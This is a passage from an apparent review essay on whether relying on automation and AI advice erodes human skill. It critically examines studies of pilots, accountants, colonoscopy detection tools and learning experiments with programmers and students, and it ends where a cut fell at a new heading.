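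The experiment also can't show whether using the software preserved any skill, because it had no group that stopped flight planning between the first and last trials. In all three groups, scores fell further the longer students went between their first and second attempts by hand. The software trials therefore did not prevent the decline, but they might have slowed it slightly or made it worse than a complete break would have. The same question applies to an operator who reads AI diagnoses every day.

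### The accountants who lost their software

A more complete failure occurred at an accounting firm that had automated its fixed-asset accounting, which tracks long-lasting property such as buildings and machines. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports, from an interview with the researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila, that the firm removed the software during a major organisational change. Its accountants then couldn't do the task, which caused serious problems for clients.

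Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, attribute the loss to growing complacency among staff and in the organisation. As people relied more on the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, to maintaining their own competence and to assessing its output. Workers and managers may both fail to notice this erosion, because a person who stops assessing the output loses practice and is less likely to discover that they can no longer judge it.

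Required validation is supposed to prevent this pattern. The case suggests that a firm can't assume its staff will keep checking software that usually works. It doesn't show whether a demanding check, such as calculating some of the accounts by hand each month, would have preserved the skill.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case, possibly the same one, in which managers at an IT service firm withdrew fixed-asset software that had seemed to work well. The paper also examines how the firm recovered.

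Case studies like these can reveal problems that a short experiment would miss, because the skill disappears during ordinary work and matters to real clients. They are much less useful for estimating how common the problem is, since firms whose accountants coped without the software would be less likely to attract researchers. It is also hard to tell from one firm's history which accountants had forgotten the task and which had joined later and never learned it.

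According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought that complacency had caught his team off guard. He could be right if the software saved enough work over the years to make up for the disruption of withdrawing it once. Rinta-Kahila objects that the firm never really made that comparison, because immediate efficiency gains outweighed an abstract worry about expertise until something went wrong.

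### What carries over to AI advice

AI advice takes over mental work, which is where the 747 pilots had the most serious trouble. The meta-analysis in the previous section also found larger losses on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. A plant operator who relies on AI to diagnose faults is therefore probably at greater risk of losing skill than a pilot who relies on an autopilot to hold a heading. But the long-haul pilots' hand-flying was worse too, so the difference is one of degree.

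The pilot studies also give a plant manager reason to doubt that twenty years of experience will protect an operator's skill. It would be more useful to ask when the operator last diagnosed a fault alone. Applying these studies to diagnosis is an inference, because their evidence comes mainly from hand-flying. If cognitive skills fade faster than manual ones, recent practice should matter at least as much for them.

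AI advice leaves people with more to do than an autopilot does, because they still make the decision. This could slow their loss of skill if they think about every case. But airline crews were also responsible for supervising their computers, and many of the pilots in the 747 study still struggled to navigate without one. Being responsible for a result evidently doesn't guarantee that people practise the steps that produce it.

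The studies don't give a reliable estimate of how fast an experienced person loses skill while using AI advice. Mengelkoch and his colleagues followed pilots who had stopped flying completely, and Volz followed beginners. The other pilot studies compared different people or tested one group once. Gan and Gan, whose review includes the main pilot studies but not Volz's experiment, likewise find that the evidence does not establish whether a change in practice itself alters people's later ability to detect errors independently. An airline could help answer this by testing pilots on navigation and fault diagnosis just before they move to a more automated aircraft and again a year later.

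## Do experienced clinicians detect less on their own after using AI?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where researchers in several countries have measured how doctors who use AI perform without it. In a Polish study, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of their unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. Studies in Norway and Japan found no such fall.

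Clinicians may therefore detect less on their own after using AI, but this has not been established. The Norwegian results are consistent with a moderate fall in detection, while the Japanese results are harder to reconcile with the Polish ones. If the Polish doctors did get worse, a change in how they searched is a more likely cause than forgetting, because three months is a short time to forget something they had done for decades.

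### Searching the bowel with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and, mostly while withdrawing it, looks for polyps, which are growths on the bowel's lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can slowly turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. Computer-aided detection (CADe) draws a box around anything in the video that resembles a polyp. The doctor then looks at the spot and decides what it is.

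CADe has a kind of validation step built in, since the doctor has to judge each box before acting on it. Judging a box gives practice in recognising a polyp, but not in noticing one unprompted in live video of wet, folded tissue. Doctors only practise noticing polyps if they keep searching as though the AI were off.

The usual measure of detection is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) point out in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* that patients of doctors with a higher ADR are less likely to die of bowel cancer after the procedure. ADR counts patients rather than adenomas, so a doctor who finds one of a patient's five adenomas gets the same credit as one who finds all five.

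CADe has done well in randomised trials. In one by Repici and colleagues, described in Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, it raised ADR from 40.4% to 54.8%. Results in routine practice have often been weaker. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that her hospital at Stanford tried CADe for three months, measured an ADR of 40.1% with it and 41.8% without, and stopped using it. Neither comparison shows whether using CADe changes how much the same doctors later detect without it.

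### The fall in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for such a change at four Polish centres that introduced CADe in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination was supposed to decide whether the doctor had the AI on. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before CADe arrived with unaided ones from the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

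The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%) before their centres had AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for differences between patients and between doctors, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower once the centres had AI (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

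Other measures in the study changed less clearly. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. Advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find these results hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

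That objection is only partly right. The adenoma count fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, nearly the same as the 21% fall in ADR, so the two measures agree and the count is just noisier. The steady rate of advanced adenomas is better evidence against a loss. But the doctors found only about 90 of these in the whole study, and the confidence interval is consistent with a fall or a rise of about half. Advanced adenomas also tend to be large, so doctors who searched a little less carefully might still find them while missing smaller growths.

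The doctors may have examined different kinds of patients in the two periods. Nobody randomised the patients, and Zhou notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether the date rule determined who had an unaided procedure after AI arrived. If doctors sometimes turned the AI on for patients who seemed likely to have polyps, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find.

The differences that the researchers did measure don't explain the fall. Women made up 62% of the patients before and 55% after. Doctors were more likely to find an adenoma in men (odds ratio 1.78), so this shift should have raised the later detection rate slightly. The adjusted odds ratio does show a larger fall than the raw odds ratio of 0.73.

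Age has a stronger effect, with an odds ratio of 3.6 for patients aged 60 or over. If doctors found adenomas in 15% of younger patients and 39% of older ones, which fits that ratio, the share of older patients would have had to drop by 25 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six points. A change in patients could still explain the drop, but it would probably have to involve something the researchers didn't record.

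Workload is another candidate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. Tired or hurried doctors may find less. The paper doesn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, so readers can't check whether they were rushing. (These are the procedures in the study, and the doctors' total workload may have risen by less.)

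The same counts make disuse an unlikely explanation. In the three months of the later period, 648 of the 1,382 procedures (47%) were done without AI, an average of 34 per doctor. Research on skill decay, mostly on people who stopped practising completely, gives little reason to expect experts who still practise every week to get noticeably worse in that time. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill so quickly, and suggests that they may have changed their habits.

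Eye tracking gives some support to the idea that using AI changes doctors' habits. Troya and colleagues (2022) found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when CADe was on. The doctors may have been searching more efficiently, or they may have been waiting for a box to appear. The experiment doesn't show whether their gaze stays narrow once the AI is off, as it would have to if this habit explained the Polish result. If the habit did carry over, working unaided almost half the time was not enough to prevent it.

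Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change more favourably, as "skill reallocation", in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. A doctor who can count on the AI to spot polyps may spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. This could improve care while the AI is on, but it doesn't help a patient examined with the AI off, because nobody is then doing the part of the search that the doctor has given up.

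Levartovsky and Kopylov, who wrote to the journal at the same time, worry about serrated lesions, a flatter type of growth that can also become cancer and that current AI detects less well. The Polish study's ADR did not count these lesions. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the loss might be larger for serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort, but they have no data on this. They describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

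### Doctors whose unaided detection held up

Mori also co-wrote the main study that found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before CADe was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Six had done more than 1,000 before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

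Instead of ADR, Pedersen and colleagues used the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national registry prefers this measure because it doesn't depend on a laboratory report. Among the experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before CADe, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal, with no statistically significant differences. Among the less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with CADe, a statistically significant increase, and then fell to 36.3% after its removal.

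The less experienced doctors probably kept none of their improvement, although that last figure suggests they kept some. Three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the final phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. If every doctor had gone back to their original rate, the mix of doctors in the final phase would have produced a rate of 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for differences between doctors, shows almost no change (an odds ratio of 1.03).

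Detection rates fell for three of the experienced doctors and rose for three. Pedersen and colleagues take this as a further sign that CADe had no overall effect. This is weak evidence because one doctor's rate is very noisy. With 100 colonoscopies in each phase, a doctor whose true rate stays at 30% could easily record a change of ten percentage points by chance. The largest change was a rise from 14.3% to 27.7%, and the later figure comes from just 47 procedures.

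*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a Japanese centre that had CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms, so its doctors worked both with and without it from 2021 to 2023. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They then kept a running tally of detection to see whether performance drifted up or down over time.

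The researchers grouped the doctors by their adenoma detection rate before computer-aided detection was introduced. Doctors who started at 25% or higher improved in their unaided procedures, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

This is encouraging, but doctors could have improved over three years for other reasons. Every doctor in the study had access to CADe, so we can't tell how much they would have improved without it. A larger gain from experience could hide a small loss from relying on AI. The researchers also excluded 70% of the centre's colonoscopy patients before matching, for reasons such as known polyps, inflammatory bowel disease and examination by a novice.

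*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an approving editorial, was published with the Japanese study in *Endoscopy*. It describes the results as the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe does not deskill doctors, but acknowledges that they come from one centre and that developers of the AI system were among the researchers. It also wrongly attributes the fall in detection in the Polish study mainly to less experienced doctors, when that study included no inexperienced doctors.

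### How far the results conflict

Reviewers have summed up this research in quite different ways. Sánchez, who last searched the literature in August 2026, reports finding only one direct study of the question, the Polish one, although the Norwegian and Japanese results were already in print. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) cites both the Polish and the Norwegian study and calls the evidence inconsistent. Side by side, the results for unaided colonoscopies are:

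| Study | Doctors | When they worked unaided | Measure | Earlier | Later | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 19 experienced | Before CADe, then between AI-assisted procedures | ADR | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway | 6 experienced | Before CADe, then after its removal | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway | 7 less experienced | Before CADe, then after its removal | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
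| Japan | One centre, no novices | Between AI-assisted procedures, for three years | ADR | Running tally | No decline | Not comparable |

The Norwegian study found no significant change, but its results don't rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the interval, 0.76, would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Polish and Norwegian intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a true effect anywhere in that range would fit both studies.

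The Norwegian data count against a loss as large as the main Polish estimate, since the Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies just outside their interval. A rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07. Chance could therefore explain the gap, though a gap this large would be unusual if the true effects were the same.

The Norwegian odds ratio is also not adjusted for changes in the patients. In the final phase, 8.0% of the experienced doctors' patients were there for a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer, down from 11.4%. Doctors find polyps in about half of such patients, so this change alone would lower the detection rate by a little under one percentage point, most of the fall that Pedersen and colleagues recorded.

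The two studies measured different things, so their odds ratios aren't directly comparable. In the trial by Repici and colleagues, CADe mainly helped doctors find adenomas under 10 mm, including many of 5 mm or less. If doctors come to depend on the AI, it is probably for finding these. A doctor who stopped noticing 3 mm adenomas would have a lower ADR in the Polish study but the same detection rate in the Norwegian one. The number of advanced adenomas found in the Polish study stayed steady, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the loss is less dangerous, because very small adenomas seldom turn into cancer.

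The timing also differed, since Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, whereas in Norway the AI had been permanently removed by the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be strongest while doctors are using AI and may disappear after they stop.

Their results can't show how quickly that might happen. The experienced doctors averaged 174 colonoscopies each in the final phase. If their detection rate had dropped by six points for the first 30 and then recovered, the average for the phase would have fallen by only one point. The first 30 matter most to a hospital whose AI has just failed.

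It is also doubtful that the experienced Norwegian doctors ever relied on CADe, since their detection rate didn't rise when they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively, much like the late-career Canadian doctors who told Barkun and colleagues that its false alarms distracted them. A doctor who ignores the boxes and searches as before has no reason to get worse without them. The Norwegian study may therefore show that access to AI is harmless to experienced doctors, without showing that relying on it is.

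None of this explains the Japanese results. Like the Polish doctors, the Japanese ones alternated between aided and unaided work, and the researchers measured ADR in both countries. The Polish doctors' average of 28.4% would even have put them above the 25% line that Okumura and colleagues used for high detectors, the group that improved. (The two studies included different kinds of patients, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.)

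A brief dip in the first three months might not show up in a three-year record, and general improvement might have hidden a loss of skill. Doctors at a centre that helps develop AI may also use it more thoughtfully than most. Alternatively, the Polish doctors' detection rate may have fallen because of busier lists or different patients rather than any loss of ability.

Together, the three studies make a large and lasting loss among experienced doctors unlikely. They are compatible with no loss, or with a small or temporary one, perhaps limited to small adenomas and to doctors who rely on the AI. Even a confirmed fall in ADR would not show how much was due to lost skill and how much to reduced effort.

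### Judging polyps instead of finding them

Finding a polyp is mostly a visual search, so colonoscopy is an imperfect guide to tasks such as diagnosing a faulty generator. Using computer-aided diagnosis (CADx), a different kind of AI, is more like those tasks. After the doctor finds a polyp, CADx predicts whether it is an adenoma or something harmless. The doctor makes the final judgement, and a laboratory later tests the tissue to identify it.

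In a 2026 conference abstract, *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues analysed 2,855 polyps that 30 doctors at a Montreal hospital had judged since 2021, 44% of them with an AI diagnosis tool (CADx). When doctors used the tool, their odds of judging a polyp correctly rose by 3.4% a month, or about 50% a year. Without it, the odds rose by 1.1% a month, which wasn't statistically significant.

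Oleksiw and colleagues conclude that CADx may help doctors improve their skills, but their results don't support this very well because the improvement was in performance with the AI on. Doctors may have learned when to trust the AI, or the software may have improved over the four years. If doctors had learned to judge polyps from CADx, their unaided accuracy should have risen too, but it rose slowly if at all.

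According to the abstract, the hospital's unaided accuracy was not falling while AI came into use, which is mildly reassuring. But 12 of the 30 doctors never used CADx, and the unaided figures include their work, so the figures provide little evidence about the doctors who relied on it. Finding out whether CADx changes skill would require separating the unaided judgements of the ten doctors who used it for at least three-quarters of their colonoscopies from those of the 12 who never used it.

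### What patients gain while the AI is on

Budzyń and colleagues point out that a loss of unaided skill could also distort estimates of how much AI improves detection. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before they had AI, and now find them in 28% with it and 22% without it. A trial comparing their aided and unaided procedures would show a gain of six percentage points from AI, even though they detect adenomas no more often with AI than they did before they had it.

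A large study at the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) avoids this problem by comparing hospitals that received CADe with hospitals that didn't. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (2026) reports that the VA randomly chose which facilities would get the devices. ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with CADe and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without, a relative gain of 4.9 percentage points for the CADe facilities. Most doctors in the comparison group presumably had no CADe to depend on, so deskilling among them is unlikely to explain the gain.

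The benefit was similar for doctors with low and high detection rates, including those whose rates started above 65%. In Norway, by contrast, only the less experienced doctors found more with CADe. The difference may be partly because the VA counted adenomas of every size.

The researchers couldn't measure the VA doctors' unaided performance because the study's databases didn't record whether the AI was on during a particular colonoscopy. A quarter of the 124 doctors who answered a survey said they worried about relying on the AI too much. Jason Dominitz, who led the study, considers deskilling an open question. He compares CADe to a car's reversing camera. Drivers used to one may have more accidents without it, but it prevents accidents when it works.

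Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that CADe makes doctors worse at finding serious growths even while it is on. They note that the Japanese doctors found more invasive cancers and high-grade adenomas (the adenomas closest to becoming cancer) in the rooms without it, and suggest that CADe's boxes draw attention away from dangerous polyps and toward trivial ones.

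Okumura and colleagues' *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports high-grade adenomas at 4.6% without CADe and 3.0% with it, and invasive cancers at 1.8% and 0.7%. The doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without CADe and 72 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each. That is 3.4 and 3.1 per hundred patients, which is nearly the same rate. The published percentages don't match these per-patient rates and make sense only as shares of all the growths the doctors found. CADe adds many small polyps to that total, which makes serious growths look rarer.

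There were 31 cancers without CADe and 16 with it. Okumura and colleagues argue that doctors are unlikely to have missed cancers through inattention, because the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and that more patients with cancer probably happened to be in the rooms without CADe. That is a reasonable defence, but if the matching failed to balance the two groups for cancer, it may also have failed to balance them for other things, including how many adenomas there were to find. The VA study, with about 334,000 colonoscopies, found no significant difference in cancer detection, which makes a large distraction effect unlikely.

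CADe probably improves overall detection at most hospitals even if the Polish result is right. Suppose doctors find adenomas in five more patients per hundred with the AI on, roughly as at the VA, and in six fewer per hundred with it off, as in Poland. The hospital would still find adenomas in more patients overall if it used the AI in more than about 55% of its colonoscopies. At 90%, it would find them in nearly four more patients per hundred on average, but the one patient in ten who had an unaided colonoscopy would be less likely to have an adenoma found than before the hospital bought the system.

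## Does AI assistance stop people from learning the skill in the first place?

In experiments, people who practised with an AI that would give them the answer usually did worse on their own afterwards than people who practised without one. The loss was small or absent when the AI gave only hints, or when people asked it for explanations and then did the work themselves. AI can therefore slow learning, but most of these experiments lasted about an hour or less, too short to show that it stops anyone from becoming an expert.

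The endoscopists in the Polish study had learned to find polyps long before they had AI, but many doctors now use it while still training. Tsim and colleagues cite a survey in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees said they used AI tools for clinical decisions, academic writing and research, although 97.1% had received no formal teaching on AI.

### Trainees as future validators

Required validation works only if the validator can recognise a wrong answer, so Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators applies to validators too. Suppose a tenth of the operators at the power station leave each year, whatever their age, and every replacement learns the job with the AI running. After seven years, more than half the crew will have learned that way. The confirmations in the log will look the same as before, but the operators making them may be much less able to spot the AI's errors.

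A decide-first step would not solve this by itself, because an operator who never learned to diagnose can only record a guess. (The guess might still teach them something if somebody explains why it was wrong.)

Perhaps future operators will only need to check diagnoses, and could learn to do that without learning to make them. Programming is a good place to test this, since people increasingly review AI-written code. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment designed around the skills a reviewer needs.

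### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that lets a Python program do several things at once. None had used Trio before. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

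Programmers who had used the AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale than those who hadn't, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). The paper describes this as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is 15.4 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. The AI did help people finish, since four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

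The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which is evidence against the idea that people can learn to check work without doing it. The evidence is tentative because Shen and Tamkin did not plan this comparison in advance. They plausibly suggest that programmers without AI got more practice fixing errors. The typical one ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user, and had to work out what had gone wrong each time. Some errors were typing slips, but to fix others, people had to understand how Trio works.

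More than half of the programmers had been coding for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. This supports Greengrass's point that seniority doesn't protect people from missing out on a new skill.

From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six groups by how they worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
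|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

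The scores in the table average 51%, which puts the average without AI at about 66%. The 12 programmers in the first three rows averaged 69%, so their ways of using AI seem to have let them learn roughly as much as they would have without it.

Nobody assigned the programmers to these groups, though, and the groups are tiny. A stronger programmer may prefer to ask about concepts, and a weaker one may need help with every error, so the table can't show that copying the first group's habits would raise anyone's score. The last row is still worrying for validation, because those four people tried to write code themselves but left the checking to the AI, and they learned the least.

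People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it in. Trainees would therefore probably learn very little from a rule that makes them copy out a diagnosis before confirming it.

The programmers who used AI seemed to have some idea that it was limiting their learning, although Macnamara and colleagues suggested that people may not notice when AI weakens their skills. The AI users rated their own learning lower than those without AI did, and some wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. They had been told to finish as fast as they could, as many people are at work, so knowing that they were learning less may not have been enough to change how they worked.

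### What happens when the AI is taken away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) reported three larger randomised experiments with 1,222 online participants in total. People solved fraction problems or answered questions about short texts, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. After about ten minutes, the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

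| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably exaggerated. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but answers from the AI counted towards the three. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 with AI, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with an unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six, which was still statistically significant (p = 0.019).

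Skipped problems counted as wrong, and in each experiment the extra skipping is about half as large as the gap in problems solved. Some of the loss may therefore be reduced effort, the same ambiguity that makes the Polish colonoscopy results hard to interpret. People who have just watched an AI solve everything, and who gain nothing from a right answer, may not bother to do the arithmetic. They may also have skipped problems because they couldn't solve them. (The difference in skipping in the second experiment was too small to rule out chance.)

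In that experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group.

Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't causal, so it doesn't establish that asking for hints protects people. The 37 people who had the AI available but said they never used it solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for the control group, even though both groups had practised alone. They were probably better at fractions, or more determined, in ways that three easy problems at the start didn't reveal. The people who asked for hints may also have differed from those who asked for answers.

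Some participants in Liu and colleagues' study may also have secretly used outside AI tools, despite being asked not to. When Shen and Tamkin gave a similar instruction in two pilot studies on one online platform, between a quarter and a third of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Cheating could have widened or narrowed the gaps that Liu and colleagues found, depending on who did it and when.

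These experiments also relate only loosely to learning a new skill. The participants were adults who had studied fractions at school and could still solve easy ones. Ten minutes of practice would mostly have refreshed what they knew, and one of the three test problems had already appeared during practice. The control group had to work through that problem themselves the first time, while people with AI could have the AI solve it.

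### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish schools

School pupils learning new mathematics are a closer match to trainees. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) compared two versions of GPT-4 with ordinary study. The participants were nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. One group practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot. Another used GPT Tutor, which teachers had helped design and which gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only resources such as the textbook.

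PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that during practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. All three groups then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor students did about as well as the control group.

In the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students' practice scores were a poor guide to what they could do alone. The control group scored lowest in practice but tied for first on the exam. Even the tutor version, which more than doubled practice scores, produced no measurable gain on the exam.

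This is stronger evidence for hints than the other two studies offer, because the kind of help each student got was assigned at random. But it doesn't quite isolate the effect of withholding answers. GPT Tutor's instructions included the solution to each problem and input from teachers, so its help may also have been more accurate. Wrong answers can't fully explain the harm from AI, since the assistant that Liu and colleagues used for fractions also had the solutions, and people still did worse after using it.

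### Trainee doctors

Trainee doctors perform better with some AI tools switched on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) pooled five randomised trials of CADe with 3,158 patients. The doctors ranged from complete beginners to independent endoscopists with fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies. These doctors found at least one adenoma in 46.2% of patients with CADe and 38.2% without it, a pooled risk ratio of 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.29). Detection of advanced adenomas showed no clear difference, but the trials included too few of these to be conclusive.

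None of the five trials tested the doctors afterwards with CADe off. Altal and colleagues say the trials support using CADe to improve performance but do not show whether it trains anyone. The most important question this research leaves open, in their view, is how CADe affects doctors' later competence without it.

People who perform better with AI often lose the improvement when they stop using it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI improved the technical work of consultants without a technical background, but the improvement disappeared when they lost access. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy study also seem to have lost their gain once CADe was removed. But they had started out without CADe, so we can't generalize from their results to trainees who have always had it.

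That trainee's weakness could last a long time. Altal and colleagues cite one study in which trainees' rate of missed adenomas fell below 25% only after about 450 colonoscopies, and another in which doctors' detection rates during training predicted their later rates, with little improvement after training. If CADe detects many of the adenomas during those first 450 procedures, the hospital may not discover what the doctor failed to learn until the system is off.

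One of the five trials, by Lau and colleagues, also gives a hint about how well trainees validate the AI's suggestions. The rate of removing growths that turned out not to be adenomas or cancer was 52.1% with CADe and 35.0% without. Experienced doctors might also have removed more harmless growths with CADe, so the trial doesn't show that inexperience caused the difference.

AI has had better results when its main purpose is teaching. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes an experiment in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify findings on breast ultrasound scans. Those who trained with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* reports that first-year residents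 who studied with AI scored higher on exams soon afterwards than those who used traditional materials, and that residents scored highest when teachers also went over the material with them.

*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, another review, covers two studies of medical students learning to read X-rays, with mixed results. Students who trained with AI on 100 cases got better at spotting hip fractures, especially if they had started with low scores. In the other study, students trained with AI on only 15 chest X-rays and did no better than a control group. The chest software was less accurate and had to look for many conditions instead of one, so the small number of cases may not be the only reason for the difference.

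In ordinary hospital work, residents use AI while trying to get through a list of patients. *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool integrated into a radiology department's normal software. Eight residents rated the severity of lung damage in 150 chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19 under three arrangements: no AI, AI on demand, and AI built into the process. With AI on demand, a resident can settle on a rating before asking for the AI's. But comparing ratings across these arrangements mainly measures how much the AI improves the work at the time, not what residents can later do without it.

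### Who has to produce the answer

Across these studies, the harm appears mostly when the AI supplies the answer and is smaller when the learner still has to produce one. The Turkish experiment, which used random assignment, supports this, and the habits of the programmers and the people solving fractions are consistent with it. Research on retrieval practice would also predict this pattern.

However, seeing an answer can help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people practised mathematics on a tutoring system, which offered some of them worked solutions written by ChatGPT. Those people improved by 17% between tests taken before and after practice, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help. Someone who is stuck can learn from a worked solution, particularly if they expect to solve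 the next problem themselves, but worked solutions are much less useful to a student who asks for one before trying each problem.

Making a first attempt isn't always enough either. The programmers who kept asking the AI to debug their code had made an attempt, and they still scored lowest. If that result holds up in a larger group, a trainee who guesses a diagnosis, sees a different one from the AI and accepts it may learn little. Much of the learning probably comes from working out why the guess was wrong.

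In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) asked directly whether people are losing the ability to verify AI output, but their evidence is weak. They surveyed between 21 and 36 students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. Participants were less confident that they could prove an answer correct on harder problems. But these were self-ratings, and participants could use ChatGPT on the problems, so the study didn't measure what they could do or verify alone. It also had no control group or statistical tests.

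Beginners' confidence is a particularly poor guide to their ability. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. A hospital will learn more about whether its trainees can check an AI's diagnosis by giving them a wrong one than by asking how confident they feel.

### From an hour of practice to a career

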